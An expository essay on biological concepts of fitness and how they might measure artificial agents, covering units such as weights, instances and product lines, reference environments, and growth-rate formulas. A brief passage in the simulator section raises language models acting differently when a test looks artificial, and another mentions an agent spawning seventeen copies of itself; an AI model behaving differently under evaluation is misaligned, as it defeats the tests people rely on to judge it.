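# Ecological fitness as a measure of artificial agents

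## What fitness means in biology

In evolutionary biology, fitness is how well suited a type of organism is to surviving and reproducing in a given environment. A dark moth may be fitter than a pale one on sooty trees and less fit on clean ones. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection uses such differences to explain why organisms suit the places they live in. Fitter types tend to become more common over many generations. The same idea can be applied to things that are not alive, since a robot can last a long or a short time in its surroundings, a program can copy itself, and a company can keep or discard a version of an AI system. But biologists have used the word "fitness" for several quantities, which can rank the same two organisms in opposite orders, and philosophers still dispute whether any of these quantities explains why one type replaces another.

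### The three conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ in their bodies or behaviour (variation). Individuals that differ in these ways must survive and reproduce at different rates, which Lewontin calls differential fitness. And parents who contribute more than others to future generations must tend to have offspring who do so too (heredity). The population evolves while all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

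Lewontin deliberately left genes and competition for scarce resources out of his requirements for natural selection. Inheritance can work through any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents, including cultural transmission. Selection can also occur when resources are plentiful. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

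Fitness can also be measured in molecules that are not alive. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of the building blocks of RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and the mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one original molecule would have left about a thousand copies after 41 minutes, and one mutant about one and a half million. Without the chemical, both types doubled in 1.0 minute. The difference in fitness disappears even though neither molecule has changed, so fitness is a property of a type in a particular environment.

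The simplest mathematical model of the process appears in Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Suppose that a large population contains only types A and B, and that all its members reproduce at the same moment, without sex, and then die. Let *p* be the share of A, and let W_A and W_B be the average numbers of offspring that members of each type leave. The share of A in the next generation is then

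$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

If half of a population is type A and the other half is type B, and each A leaves three offspring on average while each B leaves two, A's share of the population rises from 50% to 60% in one generation.

The model assumes that every offspring is an exact copy of its parent. The same chapter describes a case without exact copying, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which all three of Lewontin's conditions hold but the population does not change. Suppose two large individuals leave three offspring between them, one of which turns out small, and two small individuals leave one small offspring. The next generation again has two of each size. The large individuals reproduced more, but imperfect inheritance cancelled the effect.

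### Ecological and reproductive fitness

Before biologists defined fitness mathematically, they used the word for an organism's vigour, or for how well it fitted its surroundings. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) traces how the meaning broadened. The old sense included skill at escaping predators or building a nest, but excluded the peacock's tail, which helps the bird win mates but does not help it survive. Biologists came to see this limit as unjustified, since selection acts on the number of offspring as much as on survival. They now define overall fitness as *pe*, where *p* is the probability that an egg becomes an adult and *e* is the expected number of offspring of that adult. A trait that makes an animal robust but sterile therefore has a fitness of zero.

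Ecological fitness is the match between an organism's traits and the demands of its environment. Reproductive fitness is measured by the number of offspring or copies that a type leaves, counted for now in one generation.

Suppose a plain peacock has a 50% chance of reaching adulthood and fathers two chicks if he does, while a showy one has a 40% chance and fathers five. The plain bird copes better with foxes and hunger, but the showy bird has twice the reproductive fitness because his expected number of chicks is two rather than one.

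The same split occurs among machines. For example, two models of solar-powered weeding robot might work the same fields. The sturdy model parks in the sun before its battery runs low, steers around ditches and lasts eight years. The cheap model bogs down in mud and lasts two. Farmers like its price, so the factory builds ten cheap robots for every sturdy one. If each new unit counts as a copy, the cheap model has higher reproductive fitness, even though the sturdy model is better suited to the mud, weather and ditches.

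One could fairly object that farmers are part of the environment too, and that a low price is a good match with their budgets. If the environment includes everything that affects how many copies the factory makes, then a perfect match with the environment and a large number of copies start to look like the same thing.

### The tautology problem

Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection in 1864 as the survival of the fittest. Critics have long replied that the phrase is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the theory amounts to the claim that organisms which leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. No observation could refute that, and it explains nothing. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals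 are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

The problem also applies to the robots. If someone counts units, finds that the cheap model is multiplying, and concludes that this is because it is fitter, they have added nothing to the count.

An obvious solution is to define fitness without mentioning offspring. The philosopher Daniel Dennett provided the ideas for such a definition in 1995. It makes ecological fitness explicit: one organism is fitter than another if and only if its traits let it solve the "design problems" of its environment more fully than the other's traits do. If a thick coat solves the problem of cold, and animals with thick coats then leave more young, the coat explains why they leave more.

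The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to defining ecological fitness in terms of design problems. "Design problem" is a vague metaphor, since nobody set the organism a problem. If the term is taken literally, every design problem is part of the single task of leaving more descendants, so the definition is still circular, only less obviously. There is also no way to count the problems, because there would have to be one for every feature of the environment that affects survival or reproduction, and those features are probably uncountable. Without a list of problems, one cannot add up scores or even rank two organisms. It is also unclear where the relevant environment ends. Biologists who want numbers have therefore mostly ignored ecological fitness and measured reproduction, which brings back the tautology charge.

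Some of these objections are weaker when the organism is a machine. The weeding robot's designers really did set it problems, and could list them: keep the battery charged, pull weeds, and spare the crop. But the list doesn't include a way to weigh the problems against each other. If one robot pulls 10% more weeds and another tramples 5% less of the crop, neither has solved the whole set more fully until someone decides how many pulled weeds are worth one lettuce. A farmer can decide that by the effect on profit. For a wild animal, a biologist will usually use the effect on offspring, which brings back the critics' original objection.

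### Fitness as a disposition

Most philosophers of biology have preferred to keep offspring in the definition but change their role in it. On the propensity interpretation, which Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, fitness is a disposition to leave offspring, not the number an organism actually leaves. A very fit animal can die young in a flood and leave none, just as a fragile glass can go unbroken. Biologists often call the number actually left "realized fitness".

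An early version of the definition was roughly that *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* when *x* has more than a 50% chance of leaving more offspring than *y*. Another common version defines fitness as the expected number of offspring, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of an organism with a 50% chance of having no offspring and a 50% chance of having ten, whose expected number is five even though it will never have exactly five.

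These two versions can disagree. Suppose *x* is certain to leave one offspring, while *y* has a 60% chance of leaving none and a 40% chance of leaving ten. The first version ranks *x* as fitter because it will probably leave more offspring, but the second ranks *y* as fitter because its expected number is four. Brandon also pointed out that a type whose number of offspring varies from year to year can fall behind a steadier type with the same average. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey later proposed a formula over all possible lines of descent to deal with such cases.

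The reply to the tautology charge is the same for every version. "The fittest survive" now means that organisms with a stronger disposition to leave offspring will probably leave more of them. In any particular case they may not, so the claim no longer equates the number of offspring with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the critics were asking for too much. Scientists define "magnetic" by what magnets do to iron filings, and a bar's magnetism still explains why the filings moved, because it depends on the arrangement of the metal's molecules.

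This works, but the molecules provide most of the explanation. Saying that a robot model spread because it had a propensity to spread explains as little as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. The propensity is worth citing when we can also say which traits produce it, and in which surroundings. Godfrey-Smith's chapter raises a different worry, that propensities are rather strange features of the world. Every organism has some actual number of offspring, but it isn't obvious that there is also an "expected" number that reflects more than our ignorance. A biologist who doubts that there is one can still believe in natural selection and talk only about realized fitness.

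A single count is weak evidence of an agent's fitness. Suppose a fire destroys the only factory that makes the cheap robot. The robot's realized fitness for that year drops to zero, even though its disposition to sell and be rebuilt in ordinary years is as strong as ever. Estimating that disposition takes many units or many runs under the same conditions, or a good model of what could have happened.

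### Does fitness cause evolution or measure it?

Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, doubt that fitness in any sense can be the cause of evolutionary change. What they call vernacular fitness is the same as ecological fitness, an organism's overall competitive advantage from its heritable traits. It allows comparisons but gives no quantities. Predictive fitness is the rate, used in the equations of population genetics, at which a gene, trait or type should increase relative to its rivals. This rate, they write, is "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause".

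Matthen and Ariew compare fitness to the expected return on an investment, which is a numerical projection of the investment's growth, not a cause of it. If an account holds $100 in a fund that grows at 6% a year and $100 in one that grows at 2%, the account as a whole grows at 4% at first, at 4.04% after one year, and at about 5.3% after forty, because the faster fund makes up more and more of the total. Matthen and Ariew see this shift as selection. It follows from the arithmetic of unequal growth, whatever makes the funds grow, so it would be odd to list selection among the causes of the growth alongside profits and dividends.

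They also reject the view, which Elliott Sober had defended, that selection and drift are separate forces that add up like forces in Newton's mechanics. (Drift is change in the frequency of types due to chance rather than differences in fitness.) For example, an eighteen-year-old man might crash his car at night, in the rain, after three pints of beer. Statistics can show how much young men add to the accident rate, but no separate portion of this crash is due to his being young and male. Drift is also not an extra influence that is present only when the less fit type wins. When a fair coin is tossed four times, the same coin and tossing method explain both two heads and four heads, even though four heads is less likely.

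In their reply, *Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness*, Rosenberg and Bouchard (2005) concede that predictive fitness is a population statistic and an effect, not a cause. It often isn't even predictive, since biologists tend to choose the statistic after seeing the data. They argue that the cause is ecological fitness, which the theory can't do without. They also reject the coin argument. If tosses 20 to 23 in a long series all come up heads, the exact position and push of the thumb on each of those four tosses explains the run better than the fairness of the coin does. Drift likewise consists of particular births and deaths whose circumstances were unrepresentative.

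Their main argument is that counts of offspring alone can't separate fitness from chance. Suppose past counts show type *x* leaving seven offspring for every three that type *y* leaves, but in the next generation the ratio is five to five. Chance may have caused the difference, the 7:3 estimate may have been wrong all along, or both. Older counts can't settle it, because chance may have affected those too, and so on for the counts before them. The regress stops only if there is some way to assess fitness without counting offspring. Ecological fitness provides one, because biologists can examine the animals to see whether *x* really does have better eyesight or a thicker coat.

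Rosenberg and Bouchard's claim that this is the only way to decide seems too strong for agents that an experimenter can copy and restart. The experimenter could release the same two programs into the same simulated world a thousand times, and the effects of chance would mostly average out without anyone examining how either program works. Their argument is stronger for a history that can't be rerun, such as ten years of robot sales, or when conditions are about to change. A thousand runs in dry fields give a precise growth rate for dry fields, but predicting what happens in a wet year requires knowing that the cheap model's wheels sink in wet ground.

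The two positions recommend different work. A follower of Matthen and Ariew would count copies and report a rate together with the population and conditions in which it arose, but would never cite the rate as the reason for the spread. They would explain the spread by particulars such as battery life, price, and the way the factory fills orders. A follower of Rosenberg and Bouchard would also want to test the robots themselves before the sales figures come in, to have an independent check on those figures. An investigator could do both, and the remaining philosophical disagreement would be about whether "ecological fitness" names a real cause or is only a label for the particulars. Some philosophers think the dispute rests on a bad distinction. The abstract of a talk called *What is Evolutionary Fitness For?* (2015) describes the distinction between predictive and causal fitness as "somewhere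 between misleading and false".

### Fitness, fitness functions and reward

Computer scientists borrowed the word "fitness" from biology, but they assign it before reproduction, whereas biologists work it out afterwards. In evolutionary computing, a programmer breeds solutions to a problem by making many candidates, keeping the better ones, and copying those with small random changes. A fitness function determines which candidates are kept or copied by giving each one a score or a share of resources.

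An agent's score can differ from its fitness, which depends on how many copies it leaves. Suppose a programmer scores a hundred robot controllers by how far each one walks, makes five copies of each of the best twenty, and deletes the rest. The controller in first place may have walked ten times as far as the one in twentieth place, yet both leave five copies. The controller in twenty-first place leaves none, even if it walked only a centimetre less than the one in twentieth.

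In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This can happen to a single agent that nobody copies, so it is closer to an animal learning within its lifetime than to a population evolving.

A weeding robot might earn a reward for each weed it pulls and, after training, pull more weeds than any rival. But if it also wakes the neighbours at five in the morning, farmers may send it back and the company may build no more, leaving it with zero reproductive fitness despite its high reward. The company could instead train ten versions, add up the reward each one collects in a test field, and install the winner on every robot that leaves the factory. Total reward would then be the fitness function, because the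 company would use the same measure to train each version and to choose which one to copy.

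## Deciding what counts as an agent, a copy and an environment

Before measuring fitness, an investigator has to decide what counts as one agent, which environment to judge it in, and how long to observe it. If the company installs its winning program on 500 robots and replaces it with a different program a year later, an investigator who counts robots would record 500 survivors, but one who counts copies of the program would record 500 deaths.

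### Individuals in biology

Most animals are easy to count. A dog is one individual and each of her puppies is another. The quaking aspen is harder to count because it spreads by sending up new trunks from its roots. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on a single root system. *The Pando Problem*, a 2025 essay that compares AI systems with plants, points out that each trunk is an individual in one sense, since felling it leaves the others standing. In another sense, all the trunks together are one organism.

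Botanists call a single trunk a ramet, and everything that grew from one seed a genet. Mock, Rowe and colleagues (2008) note in *Clonal dynamics in western North American aspen* that genets can persist without sex for much longer than ramets. Suppose Pando, an aspen genet, grows 3,000 trunks in a decade and loses 2,000. That is 3,000 births and 2,000 deaths if we count ramets, but no births or deaths if we count genets, because Pando is still one organism, now 1,000 trunks bigger. If it also produced no seed, its reproductive fitness over that decade was zero, a strange result for one of the largest organisms on Earth. The new trunks share their genes and roots with the old ones, so calling them offspring would be similar to calling a child's new skin cells her children.

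Partnerships between species cause a similar problem. Some termites live with a fungus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that counting successful gene variants won't show how such a colony evolves, because some of its adaptations aren't fully biological.

Frédéric Bouchard, Rosenberg's co-author in the dispute over whether fitness is a cause, thinks plants like Pando require a different definition of fitness. Wasatch Magazine's *Pando's Persistence* describes his proposal as shifting the focus from population and reproduction to variation and persistence. He defines one lineage as fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for some chosen length of time. Leaving many offspring is one good way to persist, but gaining control of more energy is another, so Pando can be fit without producing any seedlings.

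This suits things that grow more than they reproduce, and it lets biologists assess ecological fitness without counting offspring. But the number of trunks matters only when it affects the odds of lasting. Ten trunks in a safe valley could be fitter than ten thousand on the side of a volcano. Biologists also have to decide which trunks belong to the lineage, and how much it can change before it becomes a different one.

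### Candidate units for a language model

A language model raises the same problem, but with more things that someone could treat as an individual. The table lists five of them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.

| Unit | Birth | Copying | Inheritance | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A training run produces a new set | Someone duplicates the file, or fine-tunes a new version from it | A duplicate has the same numbers; a fine-tuned version keeps much of its parent's behaviour | Someone deletes the last file |
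| Running instance, such as one conversation | A server starts it | The server starts another from the same weights | The new instance has the same weights, and the same conversation if someone copies that too | The process ends |
| Agent with its tools and memory | A user sets it up | The user duplicates the set-up | The copy has the same instructions and tools, and any memory the user includes | The user shuts it down and erases its memory |
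| Product line | A company launches the first version | The company releases a new version or a spin-off | New versions keep some mixture of the old name, character, data and weights | The company retires the last version |
| Cognitive pattern | Training first produces it | Someone copies the weights, or trains another model to have it | It affects behaviour in a similar way in the new model | Training removes it, or the last model that has it disappears |

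It is often unclear whether an artificial agent has died. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving the weights of models, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) mention in *How to Count AIs*, a paper on legal liability for AI agents. A preserved model that nobody runs is like a seed in a freezer, because it could have thousands of running instances tomorrow.

It can also be unclear what a copy includes. Arbel and colleagues note that someone copying an agent can take only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Copying the conversation passes on what the agent learned while working, whereas a baby doesn't inherit the French its mother learned and has to be taught it. In a release, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes this inheritance of acquired traits as a difference between evolving AI and living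 organisms.

Some agents start helpers. Arbel and colleagues imagine one that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or many. Biology may help answer this. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes new kinds of individual as arising when previously independent things become parts of a unit and share in its reproduction. By that standard, helpers that shut down when the job is done and never start successors are more like a plant's leaves than its offspring. The same test works for tools and memory. An agent's weights and memory are a reasonable unit if users always copy them together, but not if users usually wipe the memory.

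A product line can lose all its original parts, yet its character might survive. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that the same recognisable character can occur in different underlying systems, and that one system can persist through a change of character. *The Pando Problem* adds that developers could probably recreate a character by fine-tuning a different model. A new version could therefore inherit the old one's character without sharing any of its weights. Lewontin's heredity condition allows this, since it only requires offspring to resemble their parents. But it may be hard to identify the parents. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that when developers share improvements across lineages, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection explains less.

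Cognitive patterns are the hardest to count because nobody can simply read them off the weights. Training can still favour some over others. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), for example, it refines one persona out of the many characters a model can simulate. The pattern an observer notices may also be the wrong one to count. *Persona Parasitology*, a post that compares some AI personas to parasites, argues that the replicator is an underlying meme and that the persona is more like a symptom.

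Arbel and colleagues want the law to group AI systems by shared goals, so that a penalty falls on an agent that would change its behaviour to avoid it. That makes sense for a court, but it is a bad way to choose units for measuring fitness if we later want to ask whether fitness reveals an agent's goals, because we would already have relied on assumptions about those goals to count the agents.

### One ledger, several answers

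Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of model M on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday. On Tuesday it also starts 5,000 instances of N, a successor it fine-tuned from M. 3,000 customers each have one agent with its own memory, and 2,000 of them switch their agent from M to N overnight and keep its memory.

| What someone counts | Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday ÷ Monday |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instances of M | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
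| Distinct sets of weights in the family | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers' agents | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Instances of the product line (M and N) | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7 |
| Instances with a pattern that fine-tuning kept | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7 |
| Instances with a pattern that fine-tuning removed | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

If the unit is the instance, M has lost 80% of its population. If the unit is the model, M has just produced its first descendant. If the unit is the customer's agent, the population is the same size as before, although most of the agents now run on different weights. All three descriptions are accurate, so reporting that "the model declined" means little without specifying the unit.

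Even with the unit settled, two daily totals leave out the births and deaths between them. The 2,000 instances of M on Tuesday might be survivors from Monday, or all 10,000 of Monday's instances might have ended overnight and the company started 2,000 new ones in the morning. The ratio of Tuesday's total to Monday's is 0.2 in both cases, but the survival rate is 20% in the first and zero in the second. Telling them apart requires a log of when each instance started and stopped, and what it was copied from.

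The best unit depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether fine-tuning improved the model, it should treat M and N as two types and compare them under the same conditions. If it wants to know whether memory helps keep customers, it should count each customer's agent as a unit and compare agents that have memory with agents that don't, all running on the same weights. In general, the unit should be something that varies in the trait under study and passes that trait on when someone copies it.

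### The reference environment

The number of M's instances might have fallen for reasons unrelated to M. Perhaps Tuesday was a public holiday and few customers were at work. To make a fair comparison, we have to specify which conditions the environment includes. The philosopher Marshall Abrams calls the difficulty of doing this the problem of the reference environment.

Suppose an owl catches a mouse in a meadow. If we define the mouse's environment as the exact spot where it stood, with the owl already diving, any mouse's chance of survival there was close to zero. On that definition, every death was bound to happen, so none can be attributed to bad luck. If we include everywhere a mouse could conceivably be, such as the sea floor, the resulting chance of survival is no guide to life in the meadow. A sensible environment lies somewhere between, perhaps the meadow over one summer with the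 usual number of owls. But we can't decide whether to include the wood next door by examining the mouse. Abrams ties the environment to a particular population over a specified period, and gives a separate solution for questions about extinction.

For an artificial agent, the problem often arises when someone tests it in a simulator and uses it elsewhere. Suppose a travel company compares two booking agents, A and B, and calls it survival when a customer keeps the agent for another month. A keeps 95% of customers who stick to their plans but only 20% of those who change their minds. B keeps 80% and 70%. If a share *q* of customers change their minds, the survival rates are

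$$s_A = 0.95(1-q) + 0.20q, \qquad s_B = 0.80(1-q) + 0.70q$$

In the simulator, 10% of customers change their minds, and A scores 87.5% to B's 79%. Among the company's real customers, 40% change their minds, and B scores 76% to A's 65%. B overtakes A when *q*, the share of customers who change their minds, passes about 23%. The simulator's result is correct for simulated customers, and the company can adjust it for real ones if it knows their *q* and has separate results for customers who change their minds and those who don't.

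Reweighting can't add a condition that the simulator left out. If no simulated customer ever tries to trick the agent into a refund, the results won't show how it copes with one who does. An agent may also act differently because a test looks artificial. *The Pando Problem* argues that the behaviour of language models depends heavily on context, and that what they do in artificial-sounding ethical dilemmas is "not necessarily very informative". The essay doesn't measure this effect, but the risk is a good reason to check a simulator's rankings against a small trial with real customers.

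### The time span

Bouchard's definition of fitness doesn't specify a length of time, and the length chosen can change which agent is fitter. Suppose one scheduling agent is easy to set up and has a 95% chance of lasting a year, but depends on a platform that will close in eighteen months. A rival works on any platform but is hard to set up, so 30% of users give up on it in the first month. After that it nearly always lasts. Over one year the first agent is fitter, by 95% to about 70%. Over three years the rival is fitter, because the first agent has almost no chance of lasting after its platform closes.

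Pence and Ramsey's formula avoids choosing a span by letting the number of generations grow without limit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formula gives a fitness of zero if every possible line eventually dies out. If companies eventually retire all their current models and leave no successors, the formula will give all those models the same fitness.

Short spans have problems too. Abrams (2009) notes in *The Unity of Fitness* that the short-term mathematical properties relevant to fitness are often difficult or impossible to discover precisely, so researchers have to approximate them with fairly simple models.

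A reasonable time span for estimating fitness depends on the unit. If an instance lasts four minutes, a week covers about 2,500 of its lifetimes. A product line with one release a year probably hasn't reproduced in that week. The span should also be long enough to include rare events that could end the lineage, such as the platform closing. But the environment can change more over a longer span, so an estimate for the next ten years relies on guesses about conditions that nobody has observed.

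### When people decide what gets copied

Most of the artificial agents described so far multiply only when a person orders more copies. Biologists have long dealt with similar cases, such as farmers choosing which cows to breed. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* recounts that Darwin based his idea of natural selection on how breeders choose. According to an essay from Human Progress, control over reproduction is what distinguishes domestication in biology. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments.

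In a breeder scenario, the environment includes the breeders. For a language model, that means the tests a company uses to compare versions, what it can afford to run, and what its customers will pay for. Success under these conditions still counts as fitness, because Lewontin's conditions apply regardless of what causes some types to leave more copies than others. A friendly dog that breeders keep choosing has high reproductive fitness in that environment, even if it would soon starve in a forest.

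Boudry and Friederich agree that domestication meets this minimal definition, but they call it less Darwinian than selection in the wild because intelligent people direct it. Blind selection tends to favour selfish creatures, while breeders can favour docile ones, as they mostly have with dogs. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition between AI systems need not produce selfish systems while people control which ones reproduce. Fitness can still describe success under human selection, but their argument makes it risky to infer an agent's character from its fitness without knowing who selected the agent and why.

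A human decision can also have nothing to do with the agent's traits. If a company keeps running M only because a contract forbids it to switch before December, M's many copies are not evidence that M is fit. If the company would have decided differently had M been slower, ruder or more expensive, the decision is selection on those traits.

Including people in the environment again raises the concern that ecological and reproductive fitness are the same thing. An investigator can keep them apart by describing two environments. The working environment, used for ecological fitness, contains the tasks, customers and hazards that an agent meets while it runs. The selecting environment, used for reproductive fitness, also contains the people who order copies, along with their criteria and budgets. A booking agent that handles every customer well but costs too much to run has high ecological fitness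 and low reproductive fitness.

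## Choosing a measure based on copying

After choosing a unit, an environment and a time span, an investigator still has to turn the record of copies into a number. Biologists have several formulas for doing this, all measures of reproductive fitness. The formulas rank types in the same order when every agent copies itself at the same age, conditions stay constant rather than alternating between good and bad periods, and there is room for every agent. They can disagree when any of these assumptions fails.

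### Absolute and relative fitness

Absolute fitness is the factor by which a type's numbers change in one time step. If $N_s(t)$ is the number of agents of type *s* at step *t*, and $w_s$ is the type's absolute fitness, then

$$N_s(t) = w_s\,N_s(t-1)$$

A type with absolute fitness $w_s$ grows in number if $w_s$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Its relative fitness is $w_s/\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the population's average absolute fitness. Multiplying the type's share of the population by its relative fitness gives its share one step later, as in Godfrey-Smith's model with two types.

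Suppose a company that is cutting its budget runs 1,000 agents of type A and 1,000 of type B. A month later it runs 900 of A and 600 of B. The absolute fitness of A is 0.9, so it will die out if nothing changes. Its relative fitness is 0.9 divided by the population average of 0.75, or 1.2, and its share of the population has risen from 50% to 60%. The company needs absolute fitness to decide how many servers to book for next month. To choose between A and B, it can use relative fitness, which stays the same if a public holiday reduces both types by the same proportion.

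### Lifetime copies and growth rate

Absolute fitness works well when all agents copy themselves in step. When they don't, an investigator can record two things for each age *x*: the chance $l(x)$ that a new agent is still running at that age, and the average number of copies $m(x)$ that it then makes. The average number of copies over a whole life is

$$R_0 = \sum_x l(x)\,m(x)$$

Lifetime copies ($R_0$) leave out how soon the copies arrive. The growth rate (*r*) includes it. It is the solution of the Euler–Lotka equation:

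$$\sum_x e^{-rx}\,l(x)\,m(x) = 1$$

The factor $e^{-rx}$ discounts copies made later. In a population growing at rate *r*, a copy made at age *x* joins a population $e^{rx}$ times larger than when its parent started, so it makes up a smaller share of the total. Solving the equation gives the value of *r* at which an agent's discounted copies add up to one. The equation assumes that the survival and copying rates at each age stay constant, and that growth has gone on long enough for the mix of ages to settle.

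Suppose every agent of type A makes three copies of itself when it is three months old, and every agent of type B makes two when it is one month old. All the agents survive long enough to do this, and none makes any more copies afterward.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lifetime copies, $R_0$ | 3 | 2 |
| Euler–Lotka equation | $3e^{-3r}=1$ | $2e^{-r}=1$ |
| Growth rate per month, *r* | 0.37 | 0.69 |
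| Newest generation after 3 months, from one founder | 3 | 8 |
| Newest generation after 12 months, from one founder | 81 | 4,096 |

A makes more copies over its lifetime, but after a year B has about fifty times as many agents in its newest generation. Counting further generations doesn't fix this problem with $R_0$. Pence and Ramsey (2013) point out in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* that two types that leave the same number of offspring at different ages also have the same number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so only a measure based on time can separate them. The period also has to be long enough, because after two weeks neither A nor B has made any copies.

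The growth rate suits agents with room to expand, such as a digital organism in a nearly empty simulated world or a program that people have just started sharing.

### When agents run out of room

Neither type can keep growing like this for long. Suppose A and B run on a computer cluster with a fixed number of slots, all of them full. Which type wins depends on how the cluster turns agents away.

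One possibility is a launch queue. Each new copy gets a slot with probability *c*, whatever its type, and copies that get a slot run undisturbed. If all the agents are B, their number holds steady when 2*c* = 1, so *c* is one half. A type A agent that enters this population leaves 3 × ½ = 1.5 running copies on average, so its type spreads. If all the agents are A, *c* falls to one third, and a type B newcomer leaves only two thirds of a running copy on average. A therefore outcompetes B, as $R_0$ predicts.

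The cluster could instead shut agents down at random. Every new copy gets a slot, but each running agent survives each month with probability *u*. A population of B stays constant when *u* is one half. A newcomer of type A must survive three months before copying itself, so it leaves 3 × (½)³ = 0.375 copies on average and its type dies out. In a constant population of A, *u* is about 0.69 and a newcomer of type B leaves about 1.39 copies on average, so B replaces A, as *r* predicts.

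So if someone has measured A and B in uncrowded conditions, $R_0$ is the right measure for a full environment when crowding reduces every type's lifetime copies by the same proportion. A company that buys a new robot only when an old one wears out is a rough example. The growth rate, $r$, is the right measure when crowding reduces every agent's chance of survival by the same proportion in each time step, which could happen on cheap cloud computers that the provider can reclaim at any moment. *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) derives the result for $r$.

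Biologists have had the same trouble with organisms. The review *Evolution of fitness in life-history theory* (2000) notes that similar models may make opposite predictions depending on which of two common measures they use. It credits the solution to work that treats the evolution of life histories as a game, in which one type's success depends on what the others do.

### Good periods and bad periods

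The formulas for $R_0$ and *r* both assume that copying rates stay the same over time. If they change from one generation to the next, the numbers multiply rather than add, so the right average is the geometric mean:

$$G = (w_1 \times w_2 \times \cdots \times w_n)^{1/n}$$

Brandon's comparison of a steady type with a varying one shows the difference. One type leaves two offspring in every generation. Another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after ten generations a single founder of the steady type has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants, and a founder of the alternating type has (1 × 3)⁵ = 243. The geometric means are 2 and about 1.73. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 512 for the steady type, which is the total after nine generations.)

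When variation is fairly small, a simple approximation shows how much it lowers the geometric mean: $\ln G$ is roughly $\ln \bar{w} - \sigma^2/2\bar{w}^2$, where $\bar{w}$ is now the ordinary average over time and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. For the alternating type, this gives a geometric mean of about 1.76, close to the true 1.73. The approximation fails badly if a type ever has a generation with no copies, because one zero makes the whole product zero. For example, if every agent of a type depends on the same payment service and they all stop when it closes, the type's geometric mean is zero even if the previous ten years were excellent.

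The geometric mean is appropriate only when good and bad periods affect a whole type at once. If the number of offspring varies by place rather than by year, a large population that spreads its offspring evenly over both places doubles every generation, because half of its members leave one offspring and half leave three. The steady type also doubles, so Brandon's result does not hold for this population, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims that the result is the same when the number varies by place. A company can use the ordinary average if its agents have good and bad months independently of each other, but it needs the geometric mean if they all have their bad months together.

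### Invasion fitness

Someone who doesn't know what kind of crowding or variation to expect could use invasion fitness instead of choosing between the formulas. Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare type in an environment set by the types already established there. It directly measures whether a few agents of one type can spread in a population of the other, which is what decided the contest on the cluster.

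Metz and colleagues define it for populations whose members can be in different states, such as newly started or ready to copy. They put the number of agents in each state into a list, *N*. At every time step they multiply the list by a table of numbers (a matrix), which gives the survivors and new copies that an agent in each state contributes under current conditions. If $|N(T)|$ is the total number of agents at time *T*, the long-run growth rate is

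$$s = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\bigl(\ln|N(T)| - \ln|N(0)|\bigr)$$

Mathematicians call *s* the dominant Lyapunov exponent. For an established type, *s* is zero because its numbers neither grow nor shrink in the long run. A rare newcomer can spread if its *s* is above zero. It will normally replace the established type if that type would have a negative *s* when rare in a population of the newcomer.

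On the cluster with the launch queue, the invasion fitness of A among B is ln(1.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.14 per month. With random shutdowns, it is ln(0.375) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. This second value equals A's growth rate minus B's in uncrowded conditions (0.366 − 0.693), as follows from Metz and colleagues' result for this kind of crowding.

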